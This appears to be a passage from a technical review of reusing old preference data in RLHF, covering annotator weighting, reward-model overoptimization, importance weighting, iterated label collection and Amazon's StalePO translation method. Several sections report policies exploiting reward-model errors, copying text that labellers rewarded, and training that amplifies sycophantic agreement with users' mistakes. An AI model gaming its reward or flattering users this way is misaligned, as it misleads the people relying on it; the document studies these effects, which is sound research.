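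The policy then widens that lead. With β at 0.1 and two answers that start out equally likely, the best policy under the penalty gives the shorter answer more than 99% of the time. Group B disagrees with that answer in 70% of cases, but its preferences have almost no effect on which answer the model gives. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would only make the developer more certain of the 62%.

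The harm can also add up across several qualities. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a model is wrong in every respect for someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and style. If 70% of people share the majority view on each of three unrelated qualities, a model that follows the majority suits about 34% of people on all three.

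There is less direct evidence of how large this effect is in real reward models. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that describing the target group in the prompt didn't solve the problem. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that, on a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, training on the majority's label made models overconfident about posts on which annotators had disagreed. It only hypothesizes that the same happens in reward models, and it warns that an annotator outvoted two to one may simply have misread the post.

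### When group weights help

Weighting works well when the developer has labels from the right groups but in the wrong proportions. Suppose the model's users are split equally between A and B. Weighting each of B's labels four times as heavily as each of A's brings the pooled win rate to 50%, the true average for the users. The weighted estimate is less precise, however, and 10,000 labels give only the precision of 6,400 collected in the right proportions.

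The right proportions depend on why the developer is asking people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three purposes. If annotators stand in for the designers, they should judge as the designers would and need not represent the public. If they provide evidence, for example about which answers cause harm, including a wide range of people matters more than matching exact proportions. If they have a right to decide how the model behaves, each group's influence should roughly match its share of the population. A developer who weights labels by population share is in effect treating annotators as having that right.

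Weights also help when the model serves only one group and the developer wants to borrow data from another, as the FDA did when it used adult data to judge belimumab in children. If the model is for group B, A's labels are worth less than two of B's on length, but may deserve full weight on arithmetic. The developer should therefore set a separate weight for each topic.

Weights can't help when two groups want different answers from the same model. With equal weights in the example, the model favors neither answer, and each group gets the one it wants about half the time. Separate reward models for A and B would raise that to 70% for both. *PAFO* (2026) trains separate models in two stages. The first stage trains one reward model on everyone's data, and this model tends to learn the majority's preferences. The second trains copies of it further on each minority's data. This is similar to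 borrowing, because the minority's labels correct a model that starts from the pooled data, but the amount borrowed depends on how long the second stage runs rather than on a stated weight.

Separate models need groups that people clearly belong to. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that real preferences are more fluid than such groups imply, and that a developer may not know which group a user is in. In the kidney study, models trained on one person's choices predicted that person's choices better than a model trained on everyone's, though the pooled model was also a different type of model. Few developers have the 180 or more choices per person that this study collected.

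Group weights also require a record of who made each choice. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data lack one, though Zhang and colleagues report that 115 annotators produced the 169,352 comparisons. Meta's team released Community Alignment, a dataset designed to avoid this problem. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries as the survey. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can measure disagreement directly.

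Even complete records can't make up for responses that annotators never saw. Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models answer the survey's requests in English and found that the answers covered only 41% of people's preferences. When a model produced four answers to a request, as a developer might for a comparison, on average only 15% of the sets included one that leaned towards traditional values. A religious annotator who sees four secular answers can pick the best of them, but we can't learn from that choice whether they would have preferred a religious one, however much weight we give the label.

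The remedy was simply to prompt a single model to write four responses reflecting diverse values, which raised the share of response sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. The team then trained models to favour each set of values in turn, using PRISM's prompts and an AI judge to choose the preferred responses. Models trained on PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, beat the versions they started from only about as often as chance. Those trained on the deliberately varied responses from one model won around 70 to 90% of the time.

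## When the responses change but the judge does not: two experiments

Even last week's labels can go out of date during a single training run. A reward model is trained on comparisons of the starting model's responses, but reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy, and soon the reward model has to score kinds of response that nobody has compared. This is response shift without judgement drift, because the judges haven't changed, and it is the case in which old comparisons are most likely to stay useful.

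Two experiments tested how to reuse old comparisons. One gave more weight to comparisons whose responses most resembled the policy's current ones. The other gave full weight to every comparison from several rounds of collection. Both used a fixed reward model in place of human judges.

### How scores rise while quality falls

Researchers can't afford to ask people about every response a policy produces during training, so Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labels pairs of responses, a smaller reward model learns from those labels, and the policy trains against the smaller model. Because the gold model can score any response, researchers can track both models' scores throughout training. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the overoptimization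 that followed: as the policy moved away from the starting model, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Liu and colleagues attribute this to response shift, in which training moves the policy towards responses that were rare or missing in the original comparisons.

In an invented example, people like summaries best at 100 words. The starting model usually writes between 20 and 100 words, so the longer of two summaries tends to win. A reward model that can fit only a straight line learns that longer is better, and it is right about nearly all the old pairs. The policy then learns to write around 200 words. At that length people prefer the shorter of two summaries, so the reward model is wrong almost every time. Another million comparisons of the starting model's summaries would only estimate the same line more precisely. A reward model that could fit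 a curve might do better, but only if the old data included enough long summaries to show the length beyond which people like summaries less.

### Fresh labels in 2019

Ziegler and colleagues compared policies with and without fresh labels, giving both kinds the same total number of labels. With 5,000 labels, people preferred the policy with fresh labels 50% of the time for positive writing and 52% for vivid description. With 60,000 labels, they preferred it on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, according to the paper's results table, though the introduction gives 71% for Reddit.

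Each comparison used 1,024 texts and three judges per text, so sampling error is small, but the differences between training runs are not small. A policy trained on 60,000 labels lost to one trained on 30,000 on 60% of Reddit posts, which is hard to explain except by chance. A lead of 14 or 15 points over an even split is therefore less certain than the sample size suggests, though it appeared on both datasets.

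The style tasks may have avoided the problem because their policies barely moved from the starting model. The usual measure of this movement is the KL divergence, the average log of how many times more probable a policy makes its own responses than the starting model did. Ziegler and colleagues held it at about 10 for positive writing and 6 for description.

Fresh labels also had problems. The summarization policies learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Copying made their summaries accurate, and nobody had told the labellers to penalize it. Some labellers also seem to have checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Because labels arrived continuously, the team often noticed a fall in labelling quality only after a training run had ended. The team recommended collecting labels in batches and retraining the reward model on everything collected so far.

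### Weighting old comparisons by resemblance

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked whether a developer could correct for response shift without new labels. They used importance weighting, a standard way to estimate an average over one population from a sample of another. It multiplies each observation by how common it is in the population of interest relative to the population sampled.

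The chance of finding a particular labelled pair in the data is the product of four probabilities: that the prompt comes up, that the policy writes the first response, that it writes the second, and that the judge prefers the first. The importance weight is this product under the current policy π divided by the same product under the starting model π₀. The prompts are the same, so their probability cancels. The judge's preference cancels too, which leaves

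w = [π(chosen) × π(rejected)] / [π₀(chosen) × π₀(rejected)]

The reward model then trains on the old comparisons with each loss multiplied by its w. Mathematically, this is a power prior with a separate exponent for each comparison, except that the exponents can be greater than 1. The closest analogy in trial practice is giving more weight to past patients who resemble the new ones.

The second cancellation holds only if the judge would still give the same verdict on the same pair. If judgements had drifted, the correct weight would include the ratio of the new preference probability to the old one, and a developer who knew that ratio wouldn't need the old labels.

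Importance weights also vary widely. Suppose the starting model writes long responses 10% of the time and the current policy writes them 90% of the time. Long responses are then 9 times as common as before, and short ones are a ninth as common. The weight of a pair is the product of the ratios for its two responses, so it ranges from 1/81 for two short responses to 81 for two long ones.

| Pair | Share of old data | Share under current policy | Weight |
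|---|---|---|---|
| Both long | 1% | 81% | 81 |
| One long, one short | 18% | 18% | 1 |
| Both short | 81% | 1% | 0.012 |

If the developer has 10,000 old comparisons, 100 of them now carry 81% of the total weight, so the weighted data are only as precise as about 150 equally weighted comparisons.

Ackermann and colleagues prove that the weighted reward model approaches the best one for the current policy as old comparisons accumulate. But their bound on its error grows in proportion to the largest weight. If the largest weight is 81, a developer would need roughly 6,600 times as many comparisons as with equal weights to get the same guarantee.

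The weights are far more extreme for real text than in this example. If a policy has made each of the 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in a pair twice as likely, the weight is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Weights this large follow from the formula for the best policy under the penalty, which *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) connects to importance weighting. With β at 0.05, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's weight by exp(20), or nearly 500 million.

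The usual remedy is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power η between 0 and 1. At η = 1 the correction is complete, and at η = 0 every comparison counts equally. In the example with long and short responses:

| η | Share of weight on pairs of long responses | 10,000 old comparisons are as precise as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 152 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1,296 |
| 0.001 | 1.01% | just under 10,000 |
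| 0 | 1% | 10,000 |

Flattening the weights brings back some of the bias they were meant to remove. A developer faces the same trade-off when choosing a0.

### A light correction and a large gain

Ackermann and colleagues' method alternates between the two models:

1. Train the reward model on the old comparisons with equal weights.
2. Train the policy on 100,000 samples with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
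3. Calculate the weights from the current policy, and retrain the reward model on the same old comparisons.
4. Continue training the policy, but measure the KL penalty from the policy at the end of the previous stage instead of from the starting model.

The last two steps can be repeated. The main experiment trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, to summarize Reddit posts. A gold model with 8 billion parameters labelled 278,496 pairs of summaries and later compared the trained policies' summaries with human-written ones. The table shows the percentage of these comparisons that each policy won, and includes three stages of the corrected method. The first row is an average over three random seeds, and each of the other rows comes from a single run.

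| Task and model | Standard training | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

In the first row, the standard deviation between seeds was 2.7 points for standard training and 1.7 for the corrected method, so the gain of 10.7 points is unlikely to be luck. The biggest gain, with Pythia 2.8B, partly reflects a weak baseline, since DPO reached 64.8% on the same task. On chat, the gains were about three points. The method adds little computing time, taking 653 minutes for the main experiment compared with 549 for standard training.

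However, the method changes several things at once, and the team tested some of them separately with one run each of Pythia 1B.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.6% |
| With a reset of the optimizer and value estimates | 60.0% |
| With only the KL reference changed | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Changing the KL reference gave 7.9 of the 12.1 points, even with the original, uncorrected reward model. This is surprising if overoptimization was the main problem, because changing the reference lets the policy move further from the responses that the gold model had labelled, where the old reward model should be less reliable. The penalty seems to have limited this policy more than the reward model's errors did. Weakening the penalty also improved standard training, but not enough to match the full method.

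The importance weights were very nearly equal, so they may not explain the remaining 4.2 points. The team raised each likelihood ratio to the power η = 0.001. If the current policy makes a pair e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the starting model did, this exponent alone gives a weight of exp(0.001 × 100), or about 1.1. Before applying the exponent, the team also replaced the ratio's denominator with a mixture of 90% starting model and 10% current policy, which kept the ratio from exceeding 10. Ten to the power of 0.001 is about 1.002, so no comparison could gain more than about 0.2% in weight. At the other extreme, a log-ratio of −100 still gives a weight of about 0.9.

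Ackermann and colleagues describe their exponent as roughly taking a geometric average over the tokens in a response. But their chat responses had 106 tokens, so a geometric average would need an exponent of about 0.01, ten times as large as theirs. They also tried this larger value in a two-stage experiment without the second adjustment.

| η | Weight at a log-ratio of 100 | Weight at −100 | Win rate |
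|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 0.90 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.3 | 0.74 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 0.37 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 20 | 0.05 | 72.2% |
| Standard training | – | – | 64.4% |

The weight at a log-ratio of 100 rises from 1.1 to 20 across the versions, but the win rate shows no trend. If the weights caused much of the improvement, the win rate would probably change with them. Every version also changed the KL reference. That change alone had added nearly eight points, so it could account for most of the lead over standard training.

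The experiment lacks a run that retrains the reward model at each stage with all weights equal to 1. Retraining alone might help, because a policy learns to exploit the mistakes of one reward model, and a newly trained one may make different mistakes. Without that run, the experiment shows that a developer can get more out of old comparisons than standard training does, but gives little evidence that importance weighting is the reason.

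Importance weighting also requires the probability that the original model gave to each old response. A developer who collected the data can usually calculate this, but nobody can for a public dataset that doesn't record which model wrote each response. An earlier method, Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), avoids this requirement by using only the current policy's probability in a version of DPO. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this is a proper correction only if the original model found every response equally likely. In their tests, WPO did slightly better than DPO in three of four summarization experiments and worse in both chat experiments.

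### Four rounds of labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied the batched collection that Ziegler and colleagues recommended. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose the better answer. The team then trained a new reward model and optimized a policy against it. The policy was Pythia 410M, and the reward models had 70 million parameters in most experiments and 160 million in others.

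The team compared three ways of combining the rounds. In the fourth round they amount to the following:

| Method | Comparisons from the newest round | From the three older rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Take last | 1,000 | 0 |
| Sample | about 250 | about 750 |
| Concatenate | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Using only the last round is equivalent to setting the power prior's a0 to 0, and concatenating the rounds is equivalent to setting it to 1. Sampling treats old and new labels alike but throws away three quarters of each.

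Concatenating the data from every round worked best. Wolf and colleagues plotted the gold score against KL divergence, and concatenation had its clearest lead at a KL between 50 and 200. With the first round's reward model, the gold score dropped below zero once the policy moved past a KL of about 200. In the fourth round, it stayed above zero there with all three methods. The gains became smaller after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained with every method. Most results average eight random seeds, but those for the version that used only the last round average four.

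Concatenation had four times as much training data as the other two methods, and more data reduces overoptimization by itself. The experiment therefore shows that 1,000 new labels and 3,000 old ones are better than 1,000 new labels alone, but not how the mixture would compare with 4,000 new labels.

Comparing sampling with taking the last round is more informative, because both used 1,000 labels. Sampling did slightly better, even though three quarters of its labels were old. In this setting, an old label was about as useful as a new one.

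One reason may be that the old comparisons weren't out of date. The team reset the policy to the starting model at the start of each round. The policy then moved away from that model again, probably producing some of the same kinds of response as earlier policies had. The reward model had to be accurate along that whole path, and the older rounds covered the first part of it. A developer who continues from the latest policy doesn't retrace the path, so may get less from old labels. Wolf and colleagues tested continuing from the latest policy only with sampled data. In that test, the policy overoptimized in the second round and never recovered, which is a separate problem from outdated labels.

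They also tried borrowing from old reward models instead of old labels, by averaging the scores or the parameters of the models from every round. With 70 million parameters, neither method did much better than the latest reward model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores did almost as well as concatenation by the fourth round. Averaging scores could therefore help a developer who has kept an old reward model but lost its training data.

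Old data may also protect against forgetting. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) found that a reward model became slightly worse when trained only on comparisons between successive policies. The paper suggests that first-round data preserve what the reward model knew, but capture preferences among improved responses less well. An existing reward model, not people, had labelled the first-round data.

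### A judge that never changes

The gold model in each experiment labelled every comparison and also judged the final policies. It would label a given pair the same way in any round, so judgement drift was impossible. Old comparisons could therefore be uninformative about the current responses, but they could not be wrong.

Ackermann and colleagues repeated their experiment with a small commercial language model, GPT-4.1 nano, as the judge. The win rate was 57.0% with standard training and 70.4% with three stages. The result is therefore less likely to have depended on one gold model, but the new judge did not change during the experiment either.

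A changing judge could reverse Wolf and colleagues' ranking. If the judge in their design preferred the longer answer 70% of the time in the first three rounds and 30% in the fourth, concatenating all four rounds would give 60%, and the reward model would favour long answers. Taking only the last round would give the correct 30%. Researchers could test this by replacing the gold model between rounds, as Son and colleagues did in their simulations of changing preferences. Meta's falling accuracy on new batches could reflect a change in the responses or in the judge, so Meta can't use these experiments to decide whether to keep its old data.

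Dou, Liu and colleagues did have people judge the results in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*. They reused Anthropic's human comparisons and OpenAI's summary comparisons to train Llama 2 over several rounds, without collecting more labels. Their method, MetaRM, first adjusts the reward model so that its scores for new, unlabelled responses lie further apart. It then calculates how the adjusted model should change to fit the old comparisons, and applies that change to the model as it was before the adjustment. Old comparisons that help separate the new responses therefore have more influence.

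On harmlessness, people preferred the trained policy to the starting model on 48% of prompts after one round, 72% after three and 68% after four; the rest were ties or losses. The win rate followed a similar pattern on the other two tasks, though it peaked a round later for summaries. Each test had only 100 prompts, so any one of these declines could be chance, but the win rate fell after its peak on all three tasks, whether people or GPT-4 judged the responses.

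A plausible reason for the decline is that MetaRM increases the distance between scores without information about which response is better, so it can reinforce a mistaken ranking. The experiment suggests that old human labels can support several rounds of improvement, but it didn't compare them with fresh labels or measure whether the original annotators and the later judges agreed.

### How training enlarges a small error

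In a trial, an error in the old data has a limited effect. If past patients recovered three percentage points less often than current ones, borrowing their data can shift the estimated treatment effect by at most three points. Training a policy is different because the policy moves towards whatever the reward model overrates.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through a hypothetical case in which stress changes what some annotators prefer. If a fifth of the labels become 15 percentage points more likely to favour one response, its overall win rate rises from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits this exactly gives the response 0.12 more reward. The best policy under a KL penalty with weight β then multiplies the response's odds by exp(0.12/β). If the two responses started out equally likely, the policy would choose the favoured one 77% of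 the time at β = 0.1 and 92% at β = 0.05. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured such a shift in real preference data.

Rare errors can grow even more. In an invented example, 1% of the starting model's responses contain a made-up reference. The reward model scores these responses one point higher than the rest, though people would always prefer a response without a made-up reference. It ranks every other pair correctly. The table shows what the best policy does at different penalties, and how accurate the reward model is on pairs of that policy's responses.

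| Policy | Responses with a made-up reference | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1% | 98% |
| β = 1 | 2.7% | 95% |
| β = 0.5 | 6.9% | 87% |
| β = 0.2 | 60% | 52% |
| β = 0.1 | 99.6% | 99% |

A developer who tested the reward model on the old data would see 98% accuracy and find little to worry about. But at β = 0.2, most of the policy's responses are flawed, and the reward model does little better than guessing.

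In the last row, accuracy recovers to 99% because almost every response now has the same flaw, so pairs that would reveal the reward model's mistake are rare again. The reward model itself has not improved. New labels on pairs from the current policy would not reveal the mistake either. To find it, the developer would have to compare the policy's responses with those of an earlier model, which is another reason to keep old responses even after new labels have replaced the old ones.

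Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with exp(r/β) among the starting model's responses. The effect is small if the starting model almost never or almost always behaves that way, unless the reward gap is large compared with β.

They applied the theory to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt that contained a mistake, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the responses that agreed scored higher on average. They then sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they sampled more responses, the response they kept agreed with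 the user more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others.

Training against a reward model works because optimization amplifies the model's correct preferences, but it amplifies the mistaken ones too. So when the penalty is weak, adding a batch of old labels could make the policy worse even if the batch improves the reward model on 99% of responses and introduces only one mistake on the rest.

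Clinical statisticians face a similar problem when a team picks the past trials that make its drug look best. Liu and colleagues compare overoptimization to selective inference, the statistical study of estimates that researchers chose because of their results. In both cases, the highest estimate also tends to have the most favourable error. A trial team can avoid this by fixing its list of past trials in advance, but a developer can't do the same with the policy's responses because training is meant to change them.

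Repeated retraining doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Wolf and colleagues considered a known set of conditions under which a reward model and the policy trained against it would stabilize. One condition is that a small change in the reward model changes the policy's responses only slightly, but reinforcement learning generally violates this condition.

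## Amazon's old translation corrections: when the new model is already better

Amazon's translation data includes corrections that human translators made to the output of older systems. When Amazon upgrades the system, the new model's translations are often better than those corrections.

Dhaipule and colleagues designed a training method, StalePO, for this situation. Amazon's pipeline translates millions of segments of text a month, and paying people to correct every new model's output would cost too much. Each training example therefore combines an English source text, the old system's translation, a person's correction of that translation, and the new model's own translation. The new model was GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

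People who correct a translation tend to keep much of its wording. Across 24,220 Hindi segments, turning the old system's output into the correction took an average of 0.43 edits per word, compared with 0.52 for the new model's output. The correction was closer to the old output in 55% of segments and closer to the new model's in 24%. This shows that the old system influenced the wording, but it doesn't show that the corrections are worse than the new translations. Dhaipule and colleagues could have tested that by running their own quality checks on the corrections, but they report no such scores.

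### Why DPO can promote an inferior answer

In an invented example, a new model gives a correction a log-probability of −20 and the old translation −22. The table shows three ways training could widen the gap from 2 to 6, with β at 0.1. The last column previews the part of StalePO's loss that compares the two translations.

| Result of training | Correction | Old translation | DPO loss | StalePO's comparison term |
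|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −20 | −22 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Correction rises, old translation falls | −18 | −24 | 0.51 | −0.05 |
| Both rise | −15 | −21 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Both fall | −23 | −29 | 0.51 | −0.17 |

DPO's loss depends only on the gap, so it is the same in all three cases. But the correction becomes about 150 times as likely as before if both rise, and a twentieth as likely if both fall.

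D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that raising the probability of answers worth 8 out of 10 could harm a model whose usual answers are worth 9. This situation is common. In UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, about 80% of the preferred answers came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Making both answers less likely carries a different risk, because other answers must become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models to prefer "No" to "Never" and found that "Yes" often became much more likely. When they used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The effect was strongest for pairs of answers with similar internal representations in the model. Corrections may be prone to this effect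 because they resemble the originals, though shared wording was a poor predictor of it in these tests.

### Three constraints in one loss

StalePO combines a downward push, an anchor and a token-level penalty.

The downward push comes from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues. Each translation gets a score r, equal to β times the change in its log-probability since training began, and training minimizes

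σ(r(correction)) − σ(r(correction) − r(old translation))

The loss in the table is lowest when both translations become less likely, because the left-hand term shrinks as the correction becomes less likely and the right-hand term shrinks as the gap between their scores widens. The model therefore learns which translation is better, but not how to write either one. If the two scores could move freely, the old translation's would end up falling about twice as far as the correction's, the point at which the two terms' opposing effects on the correction's score balance.

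The anchor protects the translation the model itself produced before training, adding a penalty only if that translation's log-probability falls. A drop from −10 to −12, for example, raises the loss by 2.

The token-level penalty catches changes that cancel out over a whole sentence. Suppose a model gives each of two successive words a 50% chance, so the pair has a 25% chance. If training moves the first word to 90% and the second to 28%, the pair still has about a 25% chance, and a measure based on the whole sentence would show almost no change. At every position, StalePO compares the model's full set of next-word probabilities with the original ones, then adds the total divergence to both scores. Pushing the scores down therefore also discourages the model from drifting at individual words.

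### Results in Hindi and Turkish

Dhaipule and colleagues measured how many segments passed all seven checks: legality, markup, terminology, local formats, company style, accuracy and fluency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 5,000 segments in each language, and professional translators judged 2,000 of the Hindi ones. The table gives percentage-point changes from the untrained model.

| Method | All checks | Style | Fluency | Accuracy |
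|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hindi, automated judge** | | | | |
| Imitating the corrections | +1.8 | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 |
| DPO | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Downward push only | +0.6 | +2.3 | +0.2 | −1.2 |
| DPO with the anchor | −0.2 | +1.2 | +0.9 | −0.4 |
| DPO with the token-level penalty | +0.5 | +1.4 | +1.8 | +0.5 |
| Downward push and anchor | +7.4 | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 |
| StalePO | +14.9 | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 |
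| **Hindi, human judges** | | | | |
| StalePO | +13.8 | +15.9 | +37.3 | −3.5 |
| **Turkish, automated judge** | | | | |
| DPO | −0.2 | +0.7 | +0.4 | −0.7 |
| StalePO | +4.6 | +2.3 | +1.3 | +1.0 |

The human evaluation suggests that the Hindi gain is not just a quirk of the automated judge. The size of the gain is harder to interpret because company policy kept the team from publishing absolute pass rates. But fluency rose by 37.3 points in the human evaluation, so it must have started at 62.7% or lower, as must the share of segments that passed every check.

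Accuracy fell mostly because the model left short stretches of text untranslated. Amazon's style guide asks for everyday words, often English ones in Hindi script, instead of formal Sanskrit-derived ones. A model that has learned this preference may go too far and leave the English unchanged.

DPO had almost no effect in either language. It didn't do the damage that the invented example shows is possible, but it didn't help either. The team tuned β separately for each method but lists a single learning rate for all of them, so DPO might have done better with other settings.

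Dhaipule and colleagues conclude that all three constraints are necessary. The anchor clearly matters, since the other two left the model close to where it started. But the anchor and the downward push achieved half the full gain without the token-level penalty, and the team doesn't report a run with only the anchor and the token-level penalty.

Each result also comes from a single training run. The team repeated the translation step five times, which measures how much one trained model's output varies but not how much results vary between training runs. If training runs varied by the two or three points that Ackermann and colleagues saw, chance is unlikely to explain the Hindi gain but could more easily explain the Turkish one.

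Filtering the Hindi data may explain much of the difference between the languages. The team used another language model to keep only corrections that made the text more conversational, simplified passive sentences or tidied punctuation, so the old corrections that remained were likely to be useful. The Turkish data was not filtered, but it also had fewer examples (10,000 compared with 24,000), and the new model was already better at Turkish. A run on unfiltered Hindi data would show how much the filter contributed.

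Old corrections also make a poor test. With them as the reference translations for BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap, the model that imitated them gained 8.4 points and StalePO lost one. A developer who relied on that score would have chosen the imitating model over StalePO, even though people found StalePO better.

### An ordering can outlast its answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that plain DPO can learn from answers worse than the model's own. They removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model near or above the level of Llama 3, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. Training it to imitate the preferred answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5.

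In a larger experiment, Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. They paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model, about as capable as Tülu-3-8B-SFT, with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and always labelled the larger model's answer as better. DPO on these pairs raised the average to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 preference data, which was made using much stronger models.

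A simplified proof shows why this can work. A student model learns to prefer one teacher's yes-or-no labels to those of a weaker teacher. For an input x with labels y(better) and y(weaker), each update moves the student's parameters in the direction

(y(better) − y(weaker)) · x

The update is zero when the teachers agree, even if both are wrong, so the student learns only from their disagreements, where the better teacher is right more often. Training for too long still does harm, because the student eventually learns the teachers' errors.

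Ranking one answer above another doesn't show how far the model should move toward the preferred one. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues took a model that averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer and trained it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two. Imitating the three-heading answers reduced its average to 4.4, but DPO raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. StalePO's anchor may help by limiting how far the model moves, though it didn't prevent the loss of accuracy.

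The result depends on how good the answers are. When the preferred answers came from a model far weaker than Tülu, the gain shrank to 2.1 points. Pairs from two models much stronger than Tülu sometimes made Tülu worse, possibly because DPO lowered the probability of both answers when both were worth copying. StalePO would have the same problem with corrections that beat the new model on everything. Dhaipule and colleagues advise against using it in that case.

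Researchers disagree about how much the preferred answer's own quality matters. Pan and colleagues found it to be the dominant factor, according to *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026), a study of preference training in several languages. Geng and colleagues found that it mattered up to roughly the level of the model in training, but made little difference beyond that. They also found that a wider gap between the two answers helped, up to about half a point on a five-point scale. The overall advantage of Amazon's corrections may have been too small for plain DPO to use.

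### When a model's own responses work better

A developer could instead generate new pairs from the current model and have them judged. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared such pairs with pairs written by Qwen2.5-72B, a much stronger model. Qwen's pairs worked better for a lightly trained version of Mistral. For two instruction-tuned models, the models' own pairs worked better, though Qwen's still helped. Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 22.6% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark before training, 46.9% after training on Qwen's pairs and 48.1% after training on its own. It did best, at 50.6%, when Qwen wrote the first few tokens of each response and Llama finished it.

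*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a test for choosing between old and new pairs. For each prompt, a judge compares each of two responses from the current model with each of two old ones, for four comparisons in total. If the old responses win more than half of the comparisons across all prompts, the developer should train on the old pairs, and otherwise on new ones. The table shows how well the test predicted gains, in percentage points, on AlpacaEval 2.

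| Starting model | Comparisons won by its own responses | Gain from old pairs | Gain from its own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 62% | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Phi-2 | 23% | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| Zephyr, before preference training | 40% | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr, after training on old pairs | 66% | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Zephyr, after training on its own pairs | 58% | +8.5 | +5.5 |

The test was wrong only in the last row. Order also mattered for Zephyr, which reached 33.3% when trained on old pairs and then its own, but only 19.2% after two rounds on its own pairs. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that models are often more robust when they train first on outside data and are then corrected on their own output.

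Two papers from 2026 more strongly support using a model's own responses. Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM-9B on its own responses and improved it in 10 of 14 settings, by up to 3.6 points. With responses from a different model, aya-3B, the gains never exceeded 1.7 points and were often close to zero. They conclude that the gains depend on which model wrote the responses, not on how good the responses are. But aya-3B is a smaller, weaker model, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

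*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a simplified class of policies. With a fixed set of old responses, halving the error can take four times as many labels. If the model instead generates new responses after each round and a judge labels them, each round cuts the error by a constant factor, provided the round is large enough. This happens because a better policy generates more informative responses, which then improve the policy further.

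These results depend on being able to judge the new responses. Wang, Sun, Zhang and their colleagues all used reward models, which label a new pair for almost nothing. Amazon wanted human judgements, and already had thousands of them on old translations. Dhaipule and colleagues didn't compare StalePO with a small batch of fresh corrections at the same cost, which is the comparison that would matter most to Amazon.

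Sun and colleagues' test could also lead Amazon to discard useful data. If the new model's translations are better overall, the test favours new pairs, even though the old corrections may still be better on style. A developer in this position should compare the translations on each quality separately.

### Borrowing the difference without the level

Clinical trials offer a close analogy. Suppose that in an old trial, 30% of control patients and 40% of patients on the drug recovered. Care has since improved, and 50% of today's control patients recover without the drug. Comparing them with the old treated group's 40% would suggest that the drug does harm. It is more sensible to borrow the drug's effect relative to the old control group. The drug multiplied the odds of recovery by 1.56, and the same effect would raise today's 50% to about 61%.

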